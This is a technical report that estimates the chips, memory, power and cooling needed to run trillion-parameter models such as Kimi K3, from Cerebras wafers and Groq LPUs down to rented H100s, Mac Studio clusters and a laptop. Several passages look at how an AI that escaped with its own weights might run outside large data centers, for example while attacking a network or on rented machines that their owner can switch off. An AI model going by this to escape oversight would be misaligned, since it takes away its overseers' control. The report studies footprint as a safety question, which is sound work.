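One reason for the difference is that Cerebras keeps each layer on a single wafer. A wafer's outside links carry only 150 GB per second, a sixth of what NVLink provides for one Blackwell GPU. That is too slow for wafers to split the work within a layer, so Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism. K2.6 has 61 layers of nearly 10 GB each. Four fit on a wafer but leave only 5 GB for KV caches and everything else. Putting three on each wafer leaves about 15 GB and requires 21 wafers, which matches the reported figure, although the real layout may be different.

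Fast memory explains only part of the speed. A GB200 rack could read the weights that K2.6 uses for one token in about a tenth of a millisecond, so memory alone would allow a single user thousands of tokens per second. In practice, the GPUs spend most of their time exchanging results in every layer. On Cerebras hardware, all of a layer's experts are on the same wafer, so this exchange stays on the chip. A token moves between wafers only about 20 times in each pass through the model. At 5 microseconds per move, this adds 0.1 milliseconds per pass, while the average time per token is about 1 millisecond. Speculative decoding also contributes to the 981 tokens per second, but GPU services can use it too.

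Keeping a pipeline this long busy requires many requests at once, and their caches must all fit in the same scarce SRAM.

### Why Kimi K3 would take 59 wafers

Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, uses Kimi K3 to illustrate how the company plans an installation:

1. K3's parameters, rounded up to 3 trillion, take 1,500 GB at 4 bits each, or about 16 GB for each of 93 layers.
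2. The 24 layers with a growing KV cache get one wafer each, which leaves 28 GB per wafer for caches.
3. The other 69 layers keep only a fixed amount of data per request, so they go two to a wafer and take 35 wafers.

The total is 59 wafers. Dividing 1,500 GB by 44 GB and rounding up gives only 35, and K3's actual files would need 36. The 59 wafers hold about 1.1 TB more than the weights take up. Roughly 670 GB of this is set aside for growing caches. The other 440 GB is on the wafers with two layers, each of which has 12 GB left, enough for the fixed data but too little for a third layer.

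Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens. At 8 bits, one layer's cache for such a request takes about 147 MB, so 28 GB holds around 190 of these caches. The entire installation is also limited to around 190 requests, because each request needs space on all 24 of those wafers. A single server with eight B300s could hold about 130 requests of the same length if it stored each cache only once, but it would run them far more slowly.

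The CS-4 puts three wafers in one rack, so 59 wafers would need 20 racks. Each rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026) advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. Storing such a model's weights at 4 bits each would take at least 114 wafers, or 38 racks.

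Chieng's example describes a plan for K3, and the speed of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for large models is Cerebras's own figure. K2.6 is the largest model of known size that has been independently measured on Cerebras hardware. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Cerebras also serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers at up to 750 tokens per second, but OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size.

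This speed is expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 CS-3s, their example for running DeepSeek V4, cost as much as five GB300 racks. The CS-3s have about 1.06 TB of SRAM in total, compared with 100 TB of HBM in the racks. Cerebras's director of product marketing told VentureBeat that hosting K2.6 also limits which other large models the company can offer at the same time. Even so, OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity by 2028.

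### Groq chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs

Groq, another American company, took the opposite approach to chip size. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its staff in December 2025. Nvidia now sells the Groq 3 LPU ("language processing unit") as an addition to its Vera Rubin racks.

NVIDIA lists 500 MB of SRAM per LPU, with a bandwidth of 150 TB per second. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM at 22 TB per second, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. The LPU's memory is therefore about seven times as fast but has less than 1/500 of the capacity. An LPX rack links 256 LPUs for a total of 128 GB of SRAM, a little less than the HBM in a single H200.

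K2.6's weights would fill 1,190 LPUs, or five racks, and K3's would fill 3,122, or 13 racks. A single K3 layer would take more than 30 chips, so the LPUs have to share the work within each layer. Their links are eight times as fast as those of a whole CS-3 wafer. Software also schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, which avoids much of the coordination that slows down GPUs.

The LPUs can share the work with GPUs in two ways. In the first, described in daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, the GPUs handle all of prefill. During decode, they also run the attention step of each layer, because the KV caches are in their HBM. They send the result to the LPUs, which run the experts and send their output back for the next layer.

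This arrangement keeps the caches out of SRAM, but most of the weights still have to fit there. K3's routed experts take up 1,446 GB, which would need 12 LPX racks in addition to the GPUs. The number of racks would almost double if the LPUs had to store the weights in 8 bits, the precision at which Nvidia rates their arithmetic.

Nvidia is aiming for up to 1,500 tokens per second for agents, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). At that speed, a model with 92 expert layers has only about 7 microseconds for each layer, including the trip to the LPUs and back. Speculative decoding would allow more time per layer.

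The second way is to use the LPUs only for the small drafting model in speculative decoding, which needs much less SRAM. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) explains that the LPUs and GPUs keep separate caches and exchange only the draft tokens. The large model stays in HBM, so one LPX rack might be enough.

The available measurement is weak evidence of how fast trillion-parameter models would run. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis recorded 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens, but the model was Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters and fits in one rack's SRAM. For larger models, NVIDIA gives projections based on a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. At about 4 bits per weight, that model would fill the SRAM of eight or nine LPX racks.

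According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's presentation showed LPUs raising the speed per user by up to five times. Moving more work to the LPUs reduced the system's total output per unit of power, so GPUs alone remain the better choice when users don't need fast responses.

### Inference chips that use DRAM

Other inference chips have large amounts of DRAM. The design of Google's TPU 8i may lower the cost of serving a model, but the chip has as much HBM as a B300, so storing a model takes the same number of chips.

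Inference chips can also use LPDDR, the type of DRAM found in phones and laptops, which is slower than HBM but costs less per gigabyte. Qualcomm announced in October 2025 that its AI200 card would support 768 GB of LPDDR. One card could hold all of K2.6, and three could hold K3. Each user would probably get fewer tokens per second than with the same number of HBM chips, but the machine could be much smaller than a rack.

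Some systems combine the two types of memory. The LPX rack has 12 TB of ordinary DRAM as well as its SRAM, and each CS-3 comes with a server with 6 TB for idle caches. This memory can store several large models, but the chips reach their advertised speeds only on data already in SRAM. According to Futurum Group, Cerebras also lets customers run prefill on racks of AMD or Amazon accelerators, which use HBM, so that the wafers only do decode.

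### Chips with one model built in

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a model's weights into the circuitry, so the chip does not have to load them from memory. Its first chip, the HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second per user in its own tests. The HC1 is a technology demonstrator (heise online, *AI inference cast in silicon*), and its model is less than 1% of the size of K2.6.

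SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese report on the deal, says that Taalas's second chip, the HC2, is for models with around 20 billion parameters.

Fixed weights take up far less silicon than weights in SRAM. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, or fewer than seven per weight, including those in all its other circuits. Storing one weight in SRAM at 4.25 bits takes about 25 transistors, not counting those needed for arithmetic. At the HC1's density, a trillion parameters would need 125 chips with a total area of about 102,000 square millimeters. That is a little more than the area of two Cerebras wafers, compared with the 14 wafers needed for K2.6's weights. At 20 billion parameters per chip, a trillion parameters would need 50 chips.

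These are extrapolations from a small dense model. The caches would still need memory, and the chips would have to exchange results quickly. CBINEWS reports that Taalas changes only two of a chip's more than 100 layers for a new model and can prepare the design for manufacturing in about two months. But each of the 125 chips would hold a different part of a trillion-parameter model, so the model would require 125 versions of those two layers. A company that replaces its model every few months would have little time to recover the cost.

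The owner can adjust a hardwired model to some extent. According to Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, the chip supports adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. These can change how the model behaves on particular tasks, but they can't turn it into a different large model.

### Speed, chip counts and large sites

The table uses K2.6's size, 595 GB, for a trillion parameters. For chips with HBM, it sets aside 10% of the memory, as before. For chips with SRAM, the number covers only the weights.

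| Design | Memory per unit | Units for a trillion parameters | Largest model of known size shown running | Output speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU with HBM, such as the B300 | 288 GB | 3 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | About 146 tokens/s on K2.6, from the fastest GPU service in May 2026 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 3 | Not yet available | No measurement |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 14 wafers; about 20 in practice | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 981 tokens/s on K2.6 (Artificial Analysis) |
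| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 1,190 chips, in 5 racks | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 3,400 tokens/s on Gemma 4 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion fixed weights | 125 chips | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | More than 17,000 tokens/s on Llama 3.1 8B (company's test) |

The speeds in the last two rows are for much smaller models, so they do not show how these chips would compare with Cerebras on K2.6.

SRAM chips make fast hosting more dependent on large sites. K3 runs on one server of B300s, but running it on SRAM chips would take 20 CS-4 racks, or 12 LPX racks plus GPUs. Anyone with the weights can still use the slower server, so K3's minimum footprint stays the same. But an AI running outside large data centers could be at a disadvantage when speed matters, such as when attacking a computer network while defenders respond.

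Chips with large amounts of cheap DRAM could have the opposite effect. If a few cards can hold a trillion-parameter model, an ordinary office could host one, although it would serve few agents.

Hardwired chips might eventually fit a large model into an even smaller space, but an AI that had escaped with its own weights could not load them onto a chip built for another model. It would need a factory to make new chips, which would take months and involve many people. The greater risk to the argument that large hardware keeps frontier models in data centers is that companies could sell such machines in large numbers, since capable models would then be running legitimately in many other places.

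## The smallest installations that can run a trillion-parameter model

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators. By July 28, 2026, one day after the company released the weights, others were running it on 32 H100s and on 16 H200s. Since then, hobbyists and small companies have run compressed versions on desktop computers and a laptop, at a small fraction of the speed.

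### Recommended and minimum hardware

The figure of 64 is about efficiency. Moonshot has not published a minimum, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026).

vLLM's instructions for running Kimi K3 specify at least eight GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks, or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. vLLM's launch post lists 16 B200s as an alternative. Nvidia's own recipes for Kimi K3 use 16 GB200s or 32 H200s for each copy of the model.

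Eight GB300s can run a fairly capable service. In vLLM's tests, they produced 111 tokens per second for a single user, or 331 with speculative decoding. In LMSYS's long-context test, also on eight chips, 48 coding agents shared 541 tokens per second, or about 11 per agent.

To compare this with smaller machines, suppose a typical coding task requires an agent to read 100,000 tokens of new material and write 20,000. At 541 tokens per second, eight GB300s could finish roughly 2,300 such tasks a day.

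### Kimi K3 on 16 H200s

A user's report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page describes K3 running in SGLang on two servers with eight H200s each. Each chip held 102.75 GB of weights, about 5% more than an even share of the files' total size. The system took 13 minutes to start, including 11 minutes to load the weights.

The user measured its speed with different numbers of simultaneous requests, each for a response of 512 tokens.

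| Requests at once | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 43.9 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 76.9 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 84.4 | 2.6 |
| 54 | 146.9 | 2.7 |

A single request ran at only 16.8 tokens per second, or about 60 milliseconds per token. The chips' HBM could deliver the weights for one token in about 2 milliseconds, so memory speed does not explain the delay. The user blames the H200's lack of 4-bit arithmetic, which forces the software to convert K3's experts to 16 bits as it multiplies. The two servers also have to exchange results in every layer, which probably adds to the delay.

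Software for this hardware was still immature. SGLang's H200 settings worked even though its developers had marked them as unverified, but the user could not get vLLM to run on a similar two-server setup that its instructions for Kimi K3 listed as verified. vLLM loaded about 130 GB of weights onto each chip, and doubling the number of chips barely reduced that, which suggests that it was copying a large part of the model to every chip.

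### Sixteen copies of the same cache

With the weights loaded, SGLang set aside 7.95 GB on each H200 for the growing part of the KV cache, enough for 308,608 tokens, or 29% of K3's maximum context. If each chip stored different tokens, the installation could hold 16 times as many.

The memory figures show that the chips all store the same tokens. Dividing 7.95 GB (in binary units) by 308,608 tokens gives about 27.7 KB per token, which is the full size of K3's growing cache at 16 bits. If the cache were split across the chips, each would need only 1.7 KB per token.

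All users therefore share the limit of 308,608 tokens. The 54 requests fit because they were short, with room for an average of 5,700 tokens each. Two agents with 128,000 tokens of context each would fill most of the cache. Going by the speeds for one and four requests, two agents could write enough for 70 to 130 of the sample tasks per day, though time spent reading would lower that.

Splitting each context across the chips by position, as LMSYS did, could make room for nearly 5 million tokens. That would be enough for 38 agents with 128,000 tokens each, provided the chips also had space for each agent's fixed state.

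### Comparison with a full rack

At 54 requests, the H200s produced about 9 tokens per second per chip. The earlier estimate for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, 400,000 tokens per second, comes to about 5,600 per chip, or 600 times as many. This comparison is very rough, for several reasons:

- K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.6.
- H200s have slower memory than GB200s and cannot do 4-bit arithmetic.
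- The H200 software was untuned, and total output was still rising at 54 requests, the largest batch that the settings had prepared for.
- The rack figure includes speculative decoding, which the H200 installation did not use.
- The rack figure is an estimate that extrapolates from smaller installations, while the user measured the H200s' speed directly.

The rack estimate without speculative decoding, 94,000 tokens per second for 870 users, reduces the gap to about 140 times.

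Tests of K3 on newer chips also suggest that the H200 result understates what a small installation can do. LMSYS's eight GB300s produced 68 tokens per second per chip, even though the agents had long contexts. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200s in two servers and got 298 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about 19 per chip. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input, and the first token of the answer took an average of 9.4 seconds to arrive.

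### K3 on rented H100s

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a run on even older hardware: four servers with eight H100s each, connected over ordinary Ethernet. K3 would fit in the memory of 22 H100s, but tensor parallelism has to split the model's 96 attention heads and its lists of 7,168 numbers evenly across the chips. The smallest number of H100s that allows this and has enough memory is 32.

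The result was slow, at 5.8 tokens per second for one request and 14.0 in total for four. Hyperstack advertises the full million-token context and the server's settings allow it, but the cache holds only 140,352 tokens. The cache again takes about 27.7 KB per token on every chip. One agent working on the sample task would nearly fill it and could finish at most 25 tasks per day.

Renting the 32 chips cost $64 an hour. Hyperstack reports that getting the model running from scratch took 52 minutes and cost about $55, with more than half of that time spent downloading the weights. Someone who has obtained a model's weights can therefore run it without owning any accelerators, although the rented machines are still in a data center and their owner can switch them off.

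At $64 an hour and 14 tokens per second, running the model this way costs about $1,270 per million output tokens, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges.

### Clusters of desktop computers

Apple's Mac Studio is a desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share up to 512 GB of memory. This memory is about a tenth as fast as a B300's HBM, but a few of these machines can hold a trillion-parameter model without any data center hardware.

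Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested a four-Mac cluster that cost just under $40,000. AppleInsider reports that two Macs produced 21.6 tokens per second and four produced 28.3 when running Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with 1 trillion parameters that Moonshot published in 4-bit form.

Those speeds depended on a late-2025 change to Apple's software that lets linked Macs exchange data with much less delay. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens per second over the older type of connection and 25 over the new one.

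K3 also runs on Macs. MindStudio describes a cluster of four 512 GB machines, with a cable between every pair. It ran a version of K3 compressed to 817 GB, or about 2.4 bits per weight. The cluster read prompts at 238 tokens per second and generated output at 14.7. At these speeds, the sample task would take about half an hour, so the cluster could finish about 48 per day. A larger job, building the front end of a web application, took about four hours.

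A single Mac can run a somewhat smaller model. The programmer antirez reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro processes 150 input tokens per second and generates 10 to 13 on one Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. V4-Pro's published files total 865 GB, so the version on the Mac must use fewer than 3 bits per weight. The Mac could finish 30 to 40 of the sample tasks per day.

Compression on this scale changes the model noticeably. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, reports in its guide to Kimi K3 that the most likely next token matched the original model's 90% of the time with an 861 GB version and 79% of the time with a 594 GB version. The compression method matters as much as the size, since another developer's 619 GB version was far worse at predicting text than Unsloth's smaller one. These tests measure predictions one token at a time, so they don't show how often a compressed model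 would fail on a task with hundreds of steps.

### Workstations and laptops

Expert offloading allows even cheaper hardware. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports 1 to 2 tokens per second on a computer with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory. The model is compressed to 1.8 bits per weight, which raises the same doubts about quality.

The few accounts of K3 running on home workstations are secondhand and give little detail about the hardware. 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* summarizes a user's report of 0.23 tokens per second. In another summary, 0dev gives about 4 tokens per second for a roughly 2-bit version that reads input at 50 to 70 tokens per second. If these figures are right, the second machine could finish about 13 of the sample tasks per day.

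The smallest documented installation for K3 is a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. It uses a program called WASTE, which keeps 27 GB of constantly used weights in memory and reads the experts from the laptop's SSD, according to its developers' post on Hugging Face. Each token requires about 17 GB of expert weights, which the developers compressed to 3 bits each. The laptop generates about a third of a token per second. With the same files on an external USB drive, one token took 13 seconds.

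On this laptop, the model reads 0.47 tokens per second, hardly faster than it writes. The sample task would take 59 hours of reading and 17 hours of writing, or more than three days. An agent this slow could still send an occasional message or follow a simple plan, but it could not compete with a person at most computer work.

Earlier in the year, developers had used the same technique for other large models. Willison (2026) notes a report of Kimi K2.5 running on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, and also notes a 397-billion-parameter model that produced 0.6 tokens per second on an iPhone.

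The WASTE laptop is, by a strict definition, slightly below K3's minimum footprint, because its weights differ from the ones Moonshot published. The developers estimate that keeping the experts at 4 bits would increase the data read per token to 22.6 GB and require more than 64 GB of memory. Keeping everything else at 16 bits would require still more memory. A desktop computer with a few hundred gigabytes of memory and a large SSD could probably run the published model, but at less than one token per second.

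### Price, speed and number of agents

The cost of running an eight-chip server is easier to estimate than its price, which varies. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports a throughput of 1,622 tokens per second per chip, at 50 tokens per second for each user and $0.26 per million tokens. These figures imply about $1.52 per chip per hour, or $12 an hour for eight chips and around $107,000 a year. The token count probably includes input tokens, since coding agents read far more than they write.

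This result suggests that K3 may run economically on a smaller installation than Moonshot's advice implies. MI355X servers link only eight chips at full speed, yet their cost per token appears to be low. An operator would still want many of these servers to serve a large number of customers, and a 64-chip domain should do better when users want fast responses.

The Mac cluster is closer to being economical than its speed suggests. If a $40,000 cluster ran K3 continuously for three years, it would generate about 1.4 billion tokens, at $29 per million before electricity. That is about twice Moonshot's price. However, the cluster runs a compressed model, and the estimate leaves out time spent processing input.

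Desktop clusters are much less practical for running many agents. By the earlier estimate, a GB200 rack running 2,850 K2.6 agents produces about 34,000 tokens per second without speculative decoding. At the speed AppleInsider reports for K2 Thinking, matching this would take about 1,200 four-Mac clusters, costing $48 million.

The table compares the main installations. The hourly prices for GB300s and the rack are probably too low because they use the rate for AMD's chips. The H200 price uses Hyperstack's rate for H100s, and the price of a single Mac is a quarter of the price of Geerling's cluster.

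| Installation | Model | Price | Speed per agent | Agents at once | Tokens written per day | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 64 GB | K3, experts at 3 bits | A few thousand dollars | 0.33 tokens/s | 1 | 29,000 | Close to the minimum |
| One Mac Studio | V4-Pro, under 3 bits | About $10,000 | 10–13 tokens/s | 1 | About 1 million | |
| Four Mac Studios | K3, about 2.4 bits | About $40,000 | 14.7 tokens/s | 1 | 1.3 million | |
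| 32 H100s | K3 as published | $64 an hour | 3.5 tokens/s | 4, with short contexts | 1.2 million | |
| 16 H200s | K3 as published | About $32 an hour | 2.7 tokens/s | 54, with short contexts | 12.7 million | |
| 8 GB300s | K3 as published | About $12 an hour | 11 tokens/s | 48 | 47 million | Minimum that vLLM recommends |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips (estimate) | K2.6 as published | About $110 an hour | 12 tokens/s | 2,850 | 3 billion | Economical |

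## Power and cooling

A cluster of four Mac Studios can run from ordinary wall sockets. But a server with eight accelerators draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as ten American homes, and a rack of 72 accelerators draws well over 100 kilowatts. Someone who has the chips and the weights therefore also needs a building that can supply that much electricity and remove the heat.

### Why the chips sit so close together

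NVLink connects the GPUs in a GB200 rack at a speed at which electrical signals fade within a few meters of copper wire. Optical fiber carries signals much farther, but each end of a fiber needs a transceiver, which adds cost and uses power. NVIDIA (2025) describes the cheaper solution of running passive copper cables up and down the back of the rack. All 72 GPUs have to fit in one cabinet so that the cables can reach them.

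A GB200 rack draws about 120 kW, mainly because it holds 72 GPUs. That is 1.7 kW per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other processors, switches and fans. An eight-GPU B300 server uses 1.8 kW per GPU. Nine of these servers have as many GPUs as a GB300 rack and draw about the same power, but their owner can spread them across separate racks or buildings. The GB300 rack draws all its power and gives off all its heat on half a square meter of floor.

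### Rated power and power per model

Manufacturers publish a power rating for each machine so that builders can plan wiring and cooling. NVIDIA rates an eight-chip H100 or H200 server at about 10.2 kW and the B300 version at 14.5 kW. Lenovo rates a GB300 rack at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists up to 140 kW.

Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, needs far more power. Nvidia plans for 227 kW per rack at the highest power setting. Other published figures range from about 190 kW to 250 kW. The lower figure is from 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, and the higher one is from 电子产品世界's *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's release of the rack design to other manufacturers. Operators can choose lower power settings, which probably explains some of the spread.

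The table combines these ratings with the smallest practical groups of chips from earlier sections. For Cerebras, it uses SemiAnalysis's figure for a CS-4 rack, which comes to about 43 kW per wafer.

| System | Rated power | Main cooling | One copy of Kimi K2.6 | One copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-chip H200 server | 10.2 kW | Air | 10.2 kW | 20.4 kW (two servers) |
| 8-chip B300 server | 14.5 kW | Air | 7.3 kW (4 chips) | 14.5 kW |
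| GB200 NVL72 rack | 120 kW | Liquid | 6.7 kW (4 chips) | 26.7 kW (16 chips) |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 135 kW | Liquid | 7.5 kW (4 chips) | 15 kW (8 chips) |
| 8-chip Rubin server | 24 kW | Liquid | 12 kW (4 chips) | 24 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 227 kW | Liquid | 12.6 kW (4 chips) | 25.2 kW (8 chips) |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack (3 wafers) | 125–135 kW | Liquid | About 900 kW (7 racks) | About 2,600 kW (20 racks) |

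When a copy uses only part of a machine, its power figure is its share of the machine's rated power, which assumes that the other chips are doing other work. An operator who gives a whole GB200 rack to K2.6 uses 120 kW for one stored model. By the earlier estimate, that rack can run 2,850 agents with long contexts, or 42 watts per agent. In LMSYS's test, eight GB300s ran 48 K3 agents, or about 310 watts per agent.

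Machines usually draw less power than their ratings. NVIDIA notes its rating is for planning and does not predict how much power a particular workload will use. The company sells software that moves unused power allowances between racks, and claims a site designed for this can hold up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply.

### Air cooling and its limits

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat. In an air-cooled server, fans pull cool air in at the front and blow it out at the back. NVIDIA gives an airflow of 1,500 cubic feet per minute for the B300 server, or about 0.71 cubic meters per second. Warming a cubic meter of air by 1 °C takes about 1,200 joules, so the air leaves the server hotter by

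14,500 W ÷ (0.71 m³/s × 1,200 J/m³ per °C) ≈ 17 °C.

A server heats the air that passes through it, and the room's air conditioning has to cool that air before it returns to the server. At full power, one B300 server gives off 49,500 BTU of heat per hour, roughly what a central air conditioner in a large house can remove.

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four B300 servers in a rack, which together draw about 56 kW. To cool a 120 kW rack with the same rise in air temperature, fans would have to push 5.9 cubic meters of air per second through the narrow gaps in trays less than 5 centimeters tall. The fans would be loud and use a lot of power.

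Nvidia's designs use air cooling at 56 kW per rack and liquid cooling at 120 kW, so the practical limit for air in a specially designed room is probably somewhere between the two, with no exact cutoff. The limit is much lower in an ordinary server room because the air conditioning can't deliver enough cold air to one spot.

### Liquid cooling, from the chip to the outdoors

Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. Lenovo says liquid carries away 118 kW of a GB300 rack's heat. If the liquid is water and warms by 10 °C, this takes a flow of less than 3 liters per second.

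The heat leaves the building in several steps:

1. Coolant flows through cold plates, hollow metal plates that press against the chips.
2. Pipes take the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which transfers the heat to a separate loop of water. One CDU can serve several racks. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a unit with a capacity of 1,800 kW, enough for seven racks at 240 kW each.
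3. The second loop carries the heat to equipment outside, which is also what makes large sites easy to recognize from above.

The choice of outdoor equipment depends on the climate. A dry cooler is essentially a large radiator with fans, and it works only when the outside air is cooler than the water. A chiller refrigerates the water, so it works in hotter weather but uses more electricity. Epoch AI explains that some chillers blow air over their coils, while others pass the heat to a tower where evaporating water removes it.

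Warmer coolant reduces the need for chillers. Vera Rubin racks accept coolant at 45 °C, which is hotter than the outdoor air almost anywhere. Each heat exchanger uses up some of that temperature difference, so NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, but one in Arizona to need it for much of the year.

Liquid doesn't remove all the heat from the older racks. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack still releases 18 kW into the room, more than an entire B300 server. ServeTheHome describes one remedy, a rear door with a heat exchanger that cools the air as it leaves the rack. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin design cools everything with liquid.

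A liquid-cooled rack can also work in a building with no water loop. Supermicro (2025) offers units for GB200 racks that move up to 180 or 240 kW of heat from the coolant into the room's air. The coolant carries heat away from the chips, but the building's air conditioning must then remove all of it.

### The move to 800 volts

Data centers usually distribute power inside the building as alternating current at 415 or 480 volts. Each GB200 rack has power shelves that convert this to direct current at about 50 volts, and a copper bus bar carries it to the trays. NVIDIA fits eight shelves of 33 kW each, about twice what the rack needs, so the rack can keep running if some shelves fail.

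A rack's current equals its power divided by its voltage, so a 120 kW rack at 50 volts needs 2,400 amps. A Vera Rubin rack needs about 4,200 amps at 54 volts, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a bus bar that can carry 5,000 amps. The heat produced in a conductor rises with the square of the current, and NVIDIA now cools the bus bar with liquid too.

Distributing power at 54 volts becomes impractical for racks that draw much more power. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a future design called Kyber would use 600 kW per rack, according to Data Center Dynamics. At 54 volts, that would take about 11,000 amps. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* says that the power shelves alone would fill 64 units of rack height, more than the 48 units in an entire GB300 rack.

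Nvidia plans to supply Kyber racks with direct current at 800 volts, which reduces the current to 750 amps. Equipment outside the rack converts the power from alternating current, leaving more space for chips. StorageReview points out that electric vehicles and solar plants already use 800-volt systems, so some of the components exist. Existing data centers would need new electrical equipment to use these racks.

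It isn't clear when that will matter. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reports a demonstration of 800-volt power in July 2026. The same month, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cited SemiAnalysis's claim that circuit board problems had delayed the rack. Nvidia denied this, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026). The 600 kW figure may also be out of date. Lockwood noticed that the version Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to hold half as many GPUs, and suggests that it might draw 300 kW.

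### From chips to site power

A data center needs more electricity than its computers use, mostly because of cooling and losses in power equipment. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, every kilowatt of computing requires another half kilowatt for cooling and other overhead.

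Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 across the facilities in its annual survey. Weighting by facility size lowers the average to 1.36, and new sites often report 1.3 or less. These figures are annual averages, but builders have to plan for the hottest days, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

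Epoch AI also adds 14% to the power of AI servers to cover other IT equipment, such as the network between racks. These figures can be used to estimate the site power for the earlier example of 100,000 K2.6 agents with 128,000 tokens of context each, which need roughly 40 GB200 racks.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 40 racks × 72 | 2,880 |
| AI server power | 2,880 × 1.67 kW | 4.8 MW |
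| IT power | 4.8 MW × 1.14 | 5.5 MW |
| Site power, hyperscaler | 5.5 MW × 1.2 | 6.6 MW |
| Site power, other operator | 5.5 MW × 1.4 | 7.7 MW |

This comes to 66 to 77 watts per agent. The racks account for 48 of those watts, a little more than the earlier figure of 42 because the 40 racks are not completely full.

A manufacturer's plan for newer racks suggests the method is about right. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts (MW) for 16 racks holding 1,152 GPUs. The racks draw 227 kW each, or 3.63 MW in total. Adding 14% for other equipment and multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 gives 4.97 MW.

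### What existing data centers support

Most data centers have nothing close to a 120 kW rack. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked several hundred operators about the power of their racks. The most common answer for a typical rack was 4 to 5 kW, as it has been for more than a decade. The average was 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without a few very dense facilities. The densest rack was below 30 kW in 76% of data centers, between 30 and 49 kW in 11%, and higher in 13%.

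The survey records what data center operators have installed, so it understates what some buildings could support. It also counts every facility equally, which gives the largest AI sites little weight. But it probably misses many of the small server rooms in offices and universities, where racks are unlikely to be denser.

A site with low power per rack can still host an eight-chip server. A B300 server uses about as much power as three ordinary racks, so an operator can install it in one rack and leave a few others empty. NVIDIA says customers can change the layout to suit a site's limit on power per rack. The server plugs into a standard 200–240 volt supply and draws about 60 amps at 240 volts, which many small commercial buildings could provide. Two H200 servers, the other air-cooled option for the published version of K3, together need 20.4 kW.

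A server room with 100 kW of IT power could hold six B300 servers if its air conditioning could remove the heat. Each server could store a full copy of K3. If the servers performed as well as the GB300s in LMSYS's test, the room could run about 290 agents with long contexts.

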